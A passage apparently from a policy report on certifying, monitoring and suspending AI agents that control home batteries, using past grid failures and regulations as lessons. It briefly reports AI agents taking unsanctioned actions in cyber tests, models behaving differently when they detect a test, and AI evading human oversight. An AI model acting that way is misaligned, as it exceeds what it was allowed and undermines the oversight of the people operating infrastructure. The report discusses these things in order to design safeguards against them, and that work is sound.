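The grid's frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. But the fault had distorted the voltage wave and shifted it abruptly in time, and inverters that calculated frequency almost instantaneously misread the shift as a very low frequency. They were set to trip within 10 milliseconds of such a reading. Manufacturers later played a recording of the fault into their inverters, and one model made the same error. A test that lowers the frequency of a clean wave would not have revealed this error.

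Certification was part of the problem. The US electrical code required these plants to use inverters certified under UL 1741. Its tests still followed the 2003 version of IEEE 1547, which was written for small generators on local grids. NERC's standard for large plants defined a range of voltage and frequency in which a plant must not trip. Some manufacturers thought their inverters had to trip outside that range, although NERC meant only that they could. Many also believed a pause inside the range was acceptable, and some connection agreements explicitly allowed it.

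The planning models did not capture this behaviour well. For its follow-up study, NERC's task force replaced every existing solar model in the area with a generic one that paused when voltage fell. The generic model still could not reproduce the false frequency readings, which had caused most of the loss. The task force also gave every plant the same settings, as a deliberate worst case. In a simulation of the August fault, about 4,000 megawatts paused, roughly nine times the amount recorded on the day. The records may explain part of the difference, because the utility's system took a reading only about every four seconds and could have missed short pauses. NERC recommended that planners model each plant with its installed settings.

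Once engineers knew what to look for, they found eleven such losses between August 2016 and May 2017. The manufacturer whose inverters had misread the frequency agreed to make them wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency. That dealt with one cause, but NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault-Induced Solar PV Resource Disturbances Report* (2019) describes solar plants dropping out again after line faults in those two months. pv magazine USA's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022) reports that more than 100 large plants reduced their output during faults in California in 2021.

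### Installed settings in Australia

From 18 December 2021, every new grid-connected inverter in Australia had to follow a revised standard with stricter ride-through requirements. AEMO's *Compliance of Distributed Energy Resources with Technical Settings* (2023), a report by the country's energy market operator, estimates that installers set only 37 percent of new solar inverters correctly in early 2022. A year later the figure was 75 to 80 percent. Most of the remaining inverters had settings from the 2015 standard, and 4 percent of all new ones had settings meant for other countries.

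Installers choose these settings from a menu, and AEMO's *Compliance of DER with technical settings* had already noted that many menus were too complex. Most manufacturers that removed the old options, made the right one the default or labelled the old ones "obsolete" saw large improvements. Those that relied on training installers, or changed their menus only slightly, improved less. A supplier of AI agents should likewise build in the operator's limits before delivery instead of asking each installer to enter them.

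AEMO based its estimates on data that 13 manufacturers volunteered. Their combined market share was over 95 percent, but they could check only internet-connected inverters, which made up about 65 percent of new installations. Six of them checked samples of 100 to 200 units. If 80 percent of a random sample of 150 are correct, the true figure could easily be 6 points higher or lower.

Some distribution companies independently checked manufacturers' data by measuring whether inverters adjusted their reactive power as the local voltage changed. Reactive power is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current circuit without doing useful work, and inverters can use it to raise or lower voltage. The measurements mostly agreed with the manufacturers' data. The exception was a manufacturer that reported nearly 100 percent compliance, although fewer than 5 percent of its inverters responded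 correctly. The voltage response was off by default, even in inverters set to the right standard.

Correct settings did not guarantee correct behaviour in other cases either. Laboratory tests found at least one approved product that apparently failed to ride through disturbances as required. Several manufacturers sent out software updates that fundamentally changed how installed inverters behaved, and a distribution company's measurements revealed one of these changes. Some home batteries came with an external device that could disconnect the whole site during a disturbance, and manufacturers seem to have left these devices out of the certification tests. An AI agent attached to a certified battery is a similar addition, so a laboratory should test the two together.

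AEMO has suggested that accrediting devices could include monitoring them throughout their lives. The Australian evidence supports this, provided that someone other than the manufacturer takes at least some of the measurements.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) calls it the first major blackout caused by excessive voltage. Generators can lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, but they must be close to where the voltage is high, because reactive power cannot travel far without creating large voltage differences. Spain had few conventional power stations supporting voltage in the south-west, where most of its solar and wind plants were.

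Grid operators had just stopped two episodes of oscillation by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, which also raised the voltage. Plants then began to disconnect. Each disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Three groups of disconnections removed 355, 727 and 928 megawatts within about 20 seconds.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) compares the equipment's behaviour with the rules. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds details about individual settings.

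| Equipment | What the rules required | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Large conventional power stations | Match a reactive-power target at least 75 percent of the time | Several fell short |
| Solar and wind plants | Keep reactive power in a fixed proportion to output | They absorbed less as their output fell, which raised the voltage |
| Protection against high voltage | Keep plants connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age | Some plants had lower limits, or tripped without any delay |

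The 75 percent rule was a poor measure of what the grid needed. According to an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, it applied to hourly samples, and the panel did not explain why several stations missed it. A station could have complied while being off target for 2,190 hours a year, and hourly samples show little about how it responds to a voltage rise that lasts a minute. The rules did not specify how quickly a station had to react, and they set no financial penalty for missing the target. According to pv magazine, operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what generators supplied.

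Solar and wind plants made the voltage problem worse while following Spanish rules. In Portugal, plants above 1 megawatt had to help control voltage. Bialek notes that Portugal had no voltage problem of its own until Spain brought down the Portuguese grid. An operator of AI agents should monitor the state of the grid as well as the agents' compliance, in case the certificate requires the wrong behaviour.

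Power Magazine reports that the panel wants grid operators to verify protection settings and to check every unexpected trip, even on an ordinary day. An unexplained trip at a single plant does little harm, and it warns of a fault that many other plants may share. Causes can be hard to establish after the event. Bialek notes that the panel never found out why most of the last 928 megawatts disconnected.

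### Hawaii's remote update

A supplier that finds a fault in a connected fleet may be able to correct it quickly. In 2015 the inverter manufacturer Enphase and the utility Hawaiian Electric changed the settings of about 800,000 microinverters on Oahu, each serving a single solar panel, in one day. The change let them stay connected through abnormal voltage or frequency instead of shutting down at the first sign of it. IEEE Spectrum's *In One Day, 800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu* reports that they made up about 60 percent of the island's distributed solar capacity and could supply 140 megawatts, nearly as much as the island's largest conventional power station.

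Enphase's servers already exchanged data with each microinverter every five minutes, so the company only had to send new values. Enphase said this saved tens of millions of dollars in site visits, the expense that had made Germany's retrofit so slow. But the update could not add abilities that the hardware lacked. The existing microinverters did not produce the reactive power needed to regulate voltage, so Enphase could offer that function only in a new model.

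A wrong value sent through the same channel would have reached the same 800,000 devices. An attacker could also use such a channel if the devices do not check what they receive. CISA's *EG4 Electronics EG4 Inverters (Update A)* warns that one manufacturer's inverters downloaded code without verifying its integrity, which could let an attacker install malicious software.

Less than a third of the capacity that Enphase's update channel reached might be enough to cause trouble on a grid. In *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026) found 66,379 solar devices and monitoring systems worldwide that anyone could reach over the internet. They then modelled a worst-case attack on Oahu using 41.1 megawatts of exposed and vulnerable inverters. Voltage fell more than 10 percent below normal at 18 of the grid model's 37 connection points. The modelled attack used individually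 exposed devices rather than a manufacturer's update channel, and the result is an upper limit on the harm.

Cryptographic signatures offer no protection if the supplier makes a mistake or loses its signing key. Limiting how many devices can change at once helps in both cases. Suppose each of the 200,000 home batteries in the earlier example accepts updates on only one day in ten, and its own controller enforces the schedule. A bad update can then reach at most 20,000 batteries, or 100 megawatts, on the first day. An urgent security fix would also take ten days to reach every battery, so those still waiting for it should switch to their simple controllers.

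During a staged update, old and new versions will run side by side, and the laboratory should test that mixture too. Knight Capital's losses began after it installed new code on only seven of its eight servers, leaving old code on the eighth.

### When an agent's model or data changes

A schedule inside each battery does not help if the agent's AI model runs on the supplier's servers. The supplier can replace the model there, and all 200,000 batteries will follow the new one from the next minute, although nothing in the homes has changed. If the supplier rents the model from an AI company, that company may alter it or withdraw the old version. A certificate should therefore name an exact model version, and the supplier should keep that version running while it moves batteries to the new one in groups.

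Retesting everything after every change would discourage suppliers from fixing small faults. The operator could sort changes according to how they might affect the fleet's behaviour:

| Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Notice before the change | A new design for the owner's phone app; more batteries, within the certified number |
| Partial retest | A reworded prompt; a new supplier or format for price data; a new tool that gives the agent no extra control |
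| Full recertification | A different or retrained AI model; wider control authority; a fleet larger than the certified number; a new fallback controller |

The size of an edit is a bad guide to its category. Layout alone can change an agent's choices, so a new data format needs a retest even if every number stays the same. Because the supplier has a commercial reason to call a change minor, the operator should make the final decision and treat a change as major when unsure.

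A partial retest should cover the kinds of shock that the change could affect, plus a few that the supplier expects it not to affect, in case the supplier is wrong. At 300 runs per kind, as in the fleet test proposed earlier, testing four kinds takes 1,200 runs, compared with 3,000 for all ten. The laboratory should test the old and new versions on identical scenarios, since a difference between them may show up well before either misses a pass mark.

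Some changes will arrive without notice. To detect them, an operator can keep testing the agent on a fixed scenario and comparing the results with its usual ones. Suppose the certified agent responded wrongly in 2 percent of runs, and a new model does so in 10 percent. If the operator runs the scenario 100 times a day and investigates whenever six or more of that day's responses are wrong, it has a 94 percent chance of noticing the new model on the first day. An unchanged agent would cause a false alarm about once every two months. These figures assume independent runs. The method catches only changes that affect the chosen scenario.

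### How utility change rules treat a model update

American utilities already have to follow CIP-010, one of NERC's mandatory security standards, when they change computer systems that matter to the high-voltage grid. The version that took effect in 2022 requires a utility to keep a baseline record of the operating system or firmware, installed software and its versions, open network ports and security patches on each of its more important systems. The utility must authorise and document any change that departs from this baseline, and check that the change has not weakened the system's security controls.

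A vendor can change how an AI tool behaves without altering anything in that baseline, according to *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber. The article gives the example of a model update that changes the recommendation an operator sees. A vendor might also switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee might connect an approved tool to new data. The utility's change process may never catch any of these changes.

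This seems right for a model that runs on the vendor's servers, because the utility's software, ports and patches stay the same. It is less convincing for a model installed on the utility's computers, where a new model file would probably count as a new software version. The baseline does not mention models or prompts, so different utilities may interpret it differently.

Even when CIP-010 applies, its checks are about security, so an updated agent could comply with every access control and still charge batteries at the worst time for the grid. The standard would not normally apply to an agent in a home battery. An operator that wants notice of model changes should therefore require it in the connection agreement.

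### A procedure for connected agents

The steps below run from the day an agent connects to the day it disconnects. Any of them can appear to work while achieving little, so the table also gives a sign of failure for each.

| Step | What the operator does | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning check | Confirms the agent's versions and permissions, then sends a real command | The paperwork is correct but the meter shows no response |
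| Limited trial | Connects a small group with narrow permissions | The trial ends before any disturbance has tested the group |
| Wider permissions | Extends control after a set number of correct responses | Agents advance because time has passed or the supplier is impatient |
| Continuous measurement | Compares metered behaviour with the certificate | All the data comes from the supplier |
| Incident reports | Collects faults and near misses | Meters show odd behaviour that nobody has reported |
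| Suspension | Hands batteries to their simple controllers | Some batteries still follow the agent during a drill |
| Withdrawal | Cancels the certificate and the agent's credentials | Commands from the cancelled version still appear in the logs |

A trial of fixed length may end before a suitable disturbance has tested the agents. If such disturbances happen about twice a year at random times, a three-month trial has a 61 percent chance of containing none. The operator should therefore set the trial's length by the number of disturbances instead of months, as in the staged connection described earlier, and can create some by interrupting the trial group's price data.

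Operators should expand an agent's permissions one at a time, so they know which one to remove if something goes wrong. An agent that controls batteries might first be allowed to charge them at up to 1 kilowatt, then at full power, and only later to sell electricity back to the grid. A good record applies only to the version of the agent that produced it, so an agent with a new model should return to narrower permissions until it has its own record.

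An operator can measure compliance continuously by sampling homes instead of analysing every one. A random sample of 400 batteries estimates the share that comply to within about 5 percentage points. But if 1 percent of the fleet has received a new model, the sample will include only about four batteries running it, so the operator should sample each version separately. Its meters must also take readings often enough to capture the behaviour being checked. Readings every few seconds can show whether a fleet obeys a limit of 100 megawatts a minute, but AEMO recommends collecting data about every 20 milliseconds to check how inverters respond to faults.

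The operator should report results for disturbances and normal days separately, as the laboratory does. Averages can hide the failures that matter most, as Spain's 75 percent rule did.

Incident reports should include attempted actions that a safeguard stopped. If a battery's controller blocks an agent's command to charge at 50 kilowatts, no harm results, but the same error may exist in every copy of the agent. Legal reporting duties differ between countries, so the connection agreement should set its own deadline. Power Magazine reports that the Iberian panel wants grid companies and power producers to be able to supply standardised data within 24 hours of a major event. The panel also wants a permanent framework for sharing data, so that legal negotiations do not delay an investigation.

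Suspension has to be much faster than an investigation. Ampyx Cyber describes an incident in which the UK AI Security Institute found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber tests. The institute contained the most serious case within about an hour of discovering it, but a fleet of home batteries can shift a gigawatt in seconds. The operator should agree automatic triggers in advance, such as an unexplained change of more than 100 megawatts in a minute. Because the handover keeps each battery's power steady at first, a mistaken suspension does owners little harm, and the operator can set sensitive triggers. If the operator can identify the affected version, it should suspend only that one. It should restore the agent only after the supplier has found the cause and the agent has passed a retest.

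Withdrawal is for agents whose supplier cannot or will not correct a serious fault, hides a change, or falsifies records. The supplier loses its business on that grid, so withdrawal needs stronger evidence than suspension does. The batteries remain in people's homes and should keep working on their stored schedules until the owners choose another certified agent. A supplier might offer the withdrawn agent again under a new name, which is another reason to register the underlying model and prompt.

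### Expiry dates and permanent approval

Grid rules usually let old equipment keep the approval it had when it connected. According to the *Review into CER technical standards* (2023) by AEMC, the body that makes Australia's electricity market rules, the standards apply to new connections, replacement inverters and altered connections. This protects owners who bought equipment that was legal at the time, but any faults in that equipment remain on the grid until it wears out. AEMO, Australia's energy market operator, assumes in its projections that an inverter lasts ten years.

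Ending such approvals would have been expensive. After the Blue Cut fire, one manufacturer told NERC that 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to stop pausing at low voltage. Some other manufacturers had gone out of business, and laboratories had dismantled equipment used for the original tests. In some cases, owners replacing an inverter would also have had to rewire their solar panels.

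Most of these objections are weaker for AI agents. A supplier can replace software without visiting a home, and AI companies withdraw old models every few years anyway. An unchanged agent can also become unsafe as the grid changes, for example because other suppliers have connected similar fleets. Without an expiry date, there may be no reason for anyone to check it again.

The main danger of expiry dates is that they can make many agents fail at once. If 200,000 agents share a certificate that expires at midnight, and all their batteries then stop, the operator has caused the sudden loss that certification should prevent. Renewals could also become a formality, like Knight Capital's self-assessments.

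It would probably be best to approve the agent separately from the equipment. The battery, inverter and simple controller could keep a long-lasting approval, as inverters do now, while the agent's approval would last a year or until a major change, whichever came first. To renew it, the supplier would have to show that the agent passed a new set of secret test cases, and the operator would review the fleet's size and its measured behaviour during disturbances. If the agent's approval lapsed, the batteries would switch to their simple controllers in groups over several days. Owners would lose the agent's savings but keep a working battery, even if the supplier had gone out of business.

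## Deciding who writes the rules, who certifies and who can refuse connection

An infrastructure operator that tests, admits, measures and suspends agents has a lot of power over the companies that supply them, and it may know too little about AI to use that power well. In American power grids, several organisations divide this work among themselves. The arrangement developed around generators and inverters, and since 2024 the same organisations have had to extend it quickly to data centres.

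### Five jobs and who does them for inverters

Somebody has to set a safety goal, write a technical standard that achieves it, test products against the standard, admit or refuse each applicant, and act against anyone who breaks the rules later. The table describes each job for the home-battery agents in the earlier examples and lists who does the equivalent work for American inverters. FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

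| Job | For home-battery agents | For American inverters |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | No fleet may use up more than half of the free reserve | State utility commissions for local grids, FERC for the high-voltage grid |
| Writing the standard | After an outage, each agent raises its power by no more than 10 percent a minute | IEEE committees for devices, NERC for the high-voltage grid |
| Testing | A laboratory simulates an outage and measures the ramp | Private laboratories that the workplace-safety agency recognises |
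| Admitting or refusing | The operator lets the first 1,000 agents connect | The local utility |
| Enforcing | The operator suspends a version that ramps too fast | The utility by disconnecting, state commissions by order, NERC and FERC by fines |

Setting a goal means trading cost against risk, which is a political choice. State commissions can make that choice with some legitimacy because their members are elected or appointed by elected politicians. But many commissions have few engineers, and they repeat one another's work, as they did when each state had to agree on its own settings under the 2018 inverter standard.

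IEEE committees have the engineers needed to write the rules. A standard needs 75 percent approval in the ballot, and IEEE tries to stop any one interest from dominating the vote. But companies that can pay staff to attend years of meetings still have more influence than start-ups that can't, so incumbents could capture the process at this stage. Capture is less of a danger if a public body has already set the goal, because the committee then decides how to limit a fleet's response and cannot leave it unlimited.

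Laboratories are good at repeating an exact procedure, but they test only samples, and the manufacturer pays them. Utilities know their lines, own the meters and can disconnect a customer, but each sees only its own territory. NERC sees the whole interconnection, and its mandatory standards carry fines that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. Under federal law, those standards don't cover local distribution, where home batteries connect. FERC can order NERC to produce a standard, and can approve it or send it back, but cannot write one itself.

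Dividing these jobs among organisations lets one catch another's mistakes, as Australian distribution companies did when their measurements contradicted a manufacturer's compliance figures. It can also leave gaps. Before the Blue Cut fire, it seems nobody was responsible for checking that inverter certification fitted NERC's rules for whole solar plants.

### Data centres as a new kind of connection

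On 10 July 2024 a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, causing six short voltage dips in 82 seconds, according to NERC's review of the incident. Many data centres have backup power systems that count such dips. After three within a minute, a typical system switches the whole site to backup power and leaves it there until somebody reconnects it by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid, although the utility had not disconnected any of it.

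This is the 50.2-hertz problem in reverse. Each data centre protected its computers sensibly, but because they all used the same counting rule, a routine fault caused a sudden surplus of power. The frequency rose only slightly, but operators had to act to bring the voltage down.

The rules began to change after two years, in July 2026, when FERC told NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing sites (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). Then, on 22 July, nearly 3,900 megawatts of data centres switched to their own generators after another routine disturbance. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, calls this the largest such transfer in its history. The transfer disturbed voltage, frequency and power flows across the eastern half of the continent.

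The amount was 2.6 times the 2024 loss. PJM serves around 10,000 megawatts of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 more by 2030, for a total of up to 40,000. If the same share of that total disconnected at once, the grid would lose about 16,000 megawatts of demand.

NERC's members approved the proposed standards in October (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026). The standards would cover computing sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). They still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. In November, NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

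PJM's version also starts at 50 megawatts. Before connecting, new sites would have to show that they can ride through voltage and frequency disturbances. Existing sites would have to comply within a year of 16 January 2027 or of starting commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM can be stricter with existing sites than inverter rules usually are because it deals with far fewer owners. Sites of at least 50 megawatts that total 10,000 megawatts can number at most 200, compared with the 315,000 or more solar systems in the German retrofit.

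NERC made its filing four months after FERC's order, whereas the first two editions of IEEE 1547 were 15 years apart. This comparison somewhat overstates how much faster the newer process was. Engineers had worried about inverters only since about 2010, the 2018 edition covered many more functions and kinds of device, and the data-centre committees could borrow the existing idea of ride-through. The filing also came 28 months after the Virginia event, and a second, larger event happened before any rule was in force. Still, the case weakens the objection that grid rules must always lag far behind technology. They can be developed quickly when a regulator orders them and a small number of large companies have to comply.

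Developers often object that such rules will drive investment away. Cooper (2026) replies in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that Texas has adopted firm ride-through requirements without slowing development, and that the first sites built to them are about to open. Cooper has a stake in the matter as chief executive of ON.energy, a supplier to the industry. Still, a company planning a site over several years may plausibly prefer a strict rule to an unknown one.

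None of these rules governs what an AI agent decides. A data centre could ride through every voltage dip while an agent running inside it instructed 200,000 home batteries to discharge at once. The rules would not cover the batteries either, because each is ten thousand times too small to reach 50 megawatts. PJM also intends to develop limits on how fast a site's demand may rise or fall. These would affect agents indirectly, since they would apply whether a person, a timer or an agent had rescheduled the computing.

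### What European and American measures say about agents

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider of such a system must manage foreseeable risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

For this category, the supplier assesses its own compliance, and no outside laboratory has to take part. The supplier checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and puts the system on the market. After a substantial modification, it must repeat the assessment, which resembles recertification. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

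It is doubtful whether the category covers the agents that matter most here. The Act's introduction gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component. An agent that opens a breaker when a transformer overheats would probably count too, but one that charges a home battery when power is cheap might not, because its purpose is to save money. The Act also sets no limit on how many copies of a system may connect to one grid.

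American commitments concern the companies that build the models. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month. The deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed with the president in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after the auditors, so the first audits may begin before there are agreed standards to audit against. Even a thorough audit of a developer would only provide evidence about the organisation, and a grid operator would still need to know how a particular agent behaves with a particular battery.

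### The British bill and its clause on loss of control

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has something close to the fleet threshold that inverter rules lacked. *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the bill would regulate "load controllers", companies that manage the flow of electricity to smart appliances such as car chargers and heating systems. A company falls within the bill once it controls 300 megawatts in total, however small each appliance is. In a Lords debate on 14 July 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the bill's supporters justified this as a way to secure the electricity grid and protect the appliances' owners.

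At 5 kilowatts a home, a supplier would reach 300 megawatts with 60,000 batteries, so the fleet of 200,000 would be well above the threshold. But the threshold applies to each company separately. Four suppliers with 250 megawatts each would all fall below it, even if their agents ran on one AI model and could move a gigawatt together. The bill might still cover the model's developer, because authorities could designate it as a critical supplier to essential services. However, the bill's duties concern security and incident reporting, so a company could secure its systems and still run agents that all respond to the same price.

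Ministers began to add AI to the bill in October. On the 12th, the AI minister told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could deal with loss of control (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) defines this as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Narayan listed three aims: to identify and report near misses, to reduce AI-driven risk across organisations, and to investigate AI incidents so that others can learn from them.

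An opposition MP, Ben Spencer, had already moved an amendment in February on reporting failures that involved machine learning. It would have required organisations to say whether a failure was new to their sector, even if somebody had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). This resembles the near-miss reports proposed earlier for fleets.

The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and an industry consultation will follow, so the clause creates powers now and leaves the detailed duties for later. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that ministers could inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to run tests, and penalise those that refuse. The amendment came at the last stage when peers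 could make substantial changes, which left 26 October as probably the only real chance to debate it.

Smith objects to such broad discretion after so little scrutiny, and warns that Britain depends on American and Chinese models that their developers may withhold. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. The complaint about scrutiny is fair, because suppliers can't easily plan for a rule whose content is left to ministers. Delay matters less for agents that control infrastructure, because their operators lose little by waiting three months for a new model. It would do more harm where defenders need the newest model to find security flaws, but a tool that reads code doesn't need authority to control a grid.

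Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants more legislation on AI. *Guardrails for growth*, which it published on 18 November 2026, notes that Britain still has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. It lists ten gaps, including independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, the power to halt deployment, and liability.

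### Six candidates to set the rules for agents

Several kinds of organisation could take on some or all of the five jobs for agents. The ratings below are judgements, and individual organisations will differ.

| Candidate | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Reach across borders | Power to disconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator | Good on the grid, weak on AI | Months to years | Fairly good | National or smaller | Can order it |
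| Central AI authority | Good on AI, weak on the grid | Depends on its powers | Good, unless it needs developers' goodwill | National | Rare so far |
| Standards body | Good on both, if the right people attend | Years | Mixed | Often international | None |
| AI developer | Best on its own model, weak on the grid | Hours or days | Poor | Worldwide | Can switch off its model |
| Licensed private verifier | Can hire both kinds of expert | Weeks or months | Depends on who pays | Can work in many countries | Can only withdraw a certificate |
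| Infrastructure owner | Best on its own system | Seconds to days | Poor if it competes with applicants | Its own territory | Direct |

A sector regulator is the best choice to set the goal. The limits that matter for a grid are quantities such as megawatts a minute and the share of the reserve that one event may use, and an energy regulator already works with these. Such limits also address much of the worry that rules for agents will lag behind AI, because a limit of 100 megawatts a minute needs no revision when a supplier replaces its model, whereas a rule about prompts or model size might be obsolete within a year.

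Central AI authorities know things an energy regulator doesn't, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Narayan counts more than 100 technical specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute. But the Commons committee notes that the institute is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee early access to models or action when the institute and a company reach different findings. The committee also says that elected government should decide which risks society accepts, on the advice of such experts. That seems right for infrastructure too, where many of the people at risk never chose to use an agent.

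Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that some British peers want the government to have an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI. A national shutdown would be a shock to infrastructure because it would reach every fleet using the model at the same moment. Batteries would be safe if simple controllers held their power steady, but other devices might all stop. An authority with this power should therefore warn grid and network operators before using it, even if only by a few minutes.

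AI developers have the widest reach because they can change a model's behaviour in every country on the same day, and only they can give reliable notice of the change. But they earn money from each agent that connects and know little about any particular grid. Their proper duties are to disclose versions, give notice of changes and keep old versions running long enough for a staged switch.

Standards bodies could turn the regulator's goal into test procedures that laboratories in many countries share. These bodies work slowly, but that is less of a problem if the main standard contains only the method and a small group can revise the test cases every few months. IEEE did something similar on a longer timescale when it amended the inverter standard in 2014, four years before the full revision.

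### Private verifiers and false assurance

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 that governments license private regulators for AI. The government would set the required outcomes, private firms would compete to devise ways of achieving them, and AI companies would have to choose a licensed firm to regulate them. The laboratories that certify inverters are a narrower version of this, since a public agency recognises them but does not run the tests. Private firms can pay enough to hire scarce AI specialists, and several firms could test agents at once.

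The company under test is also the verifier's customer, so a verifier that fails too many products may lose business to a more lenient one. A bad certificate could be worse than none, because an operator that trusts it may watch the fleet less closely.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants across Europe for years while filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a licensed private body, had certified the company's quality system and made its inspection visits by appointment. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2017 that such bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act if evidence suggested a problem. European medical device rules now require them to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years.

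Verifiers of agents would need similar discipline from the start. The regulator, rather than the supplier, could choose the verifier, with the supplier still paying a fixed fee. The operator's meters would provide a check that the implant inspectors never had. If a fleet repeatedly departs from its certificate, the regulator can examine other fleets approved by the same verifier and withdraw its licence if they show the same pattern. Britain's government plans to support verification of AI companies' claims, but the Cabinet Office has promised details only "in the coming months".

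### Owners that refuse: banks and telephone companies

Infrastructure owners can refuse agents without waiting for anyone, and some banks already do. Hale (2026) published *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* in October. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026) attributes the restrictions to the banks' concerns about unauthorised transactions, security and liability for payments. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents*, names JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley. British banks moved to block agents in November.

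Banks are cautious partly because of liability, which also accounts for some of the customers' risk. Under Regulation E, the American rule on electronic payments, a bank must normally bear most of the loss from a transfer that the customer did not authorise. Customers who give somebody else the means of access generally lose this protection for that person's transfers until they tell the bank to stop accepting them. Beliūnas argues that customers who share a password with an agent may therefore bear the losses. It seems unsettled how the rule applies when a customer gives access to a program instead of a person.

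Refusal is quick and gives complete protection if it works. But it is a crude permanent policy because it treats careful and careless agents alike and gives careful ones no way to earn admission. It may also encourage agents to pose as their owners, which would make them harder to count. The system's owner may also be choosing its own competitors. Beliūnas reports that some of the banks blocking agents are also helping to design an official way in for Meta. That may be sensible security work, but a smaller company without such a partnership could reasonably suspect the banks of choosing their competitors.

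European payment law already limits this kind of refusal. The rules took effect in 2018, and Britain kept them after leaving the EU. A public authority licenses firms that read account data or start payments for customers. A bank may refuse a licensed firm only for justified and documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the authority. The authority therefore decides which firms are qualified, while the bank can still react to a threat.

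American telephone companies took longer to reach a similar arrangement. AT&T used to forbid customers from attaching other companies' equipment, arguing that it might harm the network. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) struck down the ban in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to telephone lines. AT&T then required a protective unit, which it rented to customers, between its lines and outside equipment. From the mid-1970s, the FCC registered equipment that passed published tests for harm to the network, and customers could connect it without AT&T's unit. A telephone company could still cut off a device that was causing harm, but it had to tell the customer, give them a chance to fix the fault and explain how to complain.

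The rules for connecting telephones suit agents well except in one respect. The harm a faulty telephone did, through a dangerous voltage or too strong a signal, mostly didn't depend on other telephones, so passing the tests once was enough. Whether an agent is safe to connect also depends on how many similar agents are already connected. A grid operator should be able to refuse a certified agent when the number of similar agents has reached a limit, provided that the operator publishes the limit and counts its own agents towards it.

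### How certification could shut out small suppliers

Certification costs fall hardest on newcomers. If a full fleet test costs $2 million, a supplier with 200,000 homes pays $10 per home, one with 20,000 pays $100, and one with 1,000 pays $2,000. That last figure is more than the supplier's agent is likely to save the owner in several years. A few large companies could easily accept a rule requiring this test, and it could remove their smaller competitors.

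A threshold based on the fleet's total power solves part of the problem, because a supplier with 1,000 homes controls 5 megawatts and only has to register. But an operator should count agents that share a model as one fleet, and most small suppliers will build on a popular model. A new supplier's first agent could then join a fleet that is already over the limit.

The cost of testing a shared part should therefore be paid only once. A laboratory could test the popular model with a standard battery controller, and the model's developer could pay or its users could split the bill. Each small supplier would then pay only to test what it had changed, such as its prompt or its source of prices. Builders of solar systems already do this when they buy a certified inverter instead of certifying one themselves.

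With these adjustments, several organisations can share the work. The energy regulator would set the limits on fleets and make the final decision in disputes. A standards body would write the test method, and licensed laboratories would apply it, with help from a central AI authority on questions about models. The grid operator would admit agents, measure them and suspend them at once if necessary, but a supplier could appeal to the regulator against a refusal or a long suspension. Somebody must also keep a register across all the operators' territories, because a fleet that is small on each local grid may be very large across the interconnection. A body like NERC would be the natural choice, although US law would have to change to put home batteries under its authority.

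### Whether liability or contracts could do the job instead

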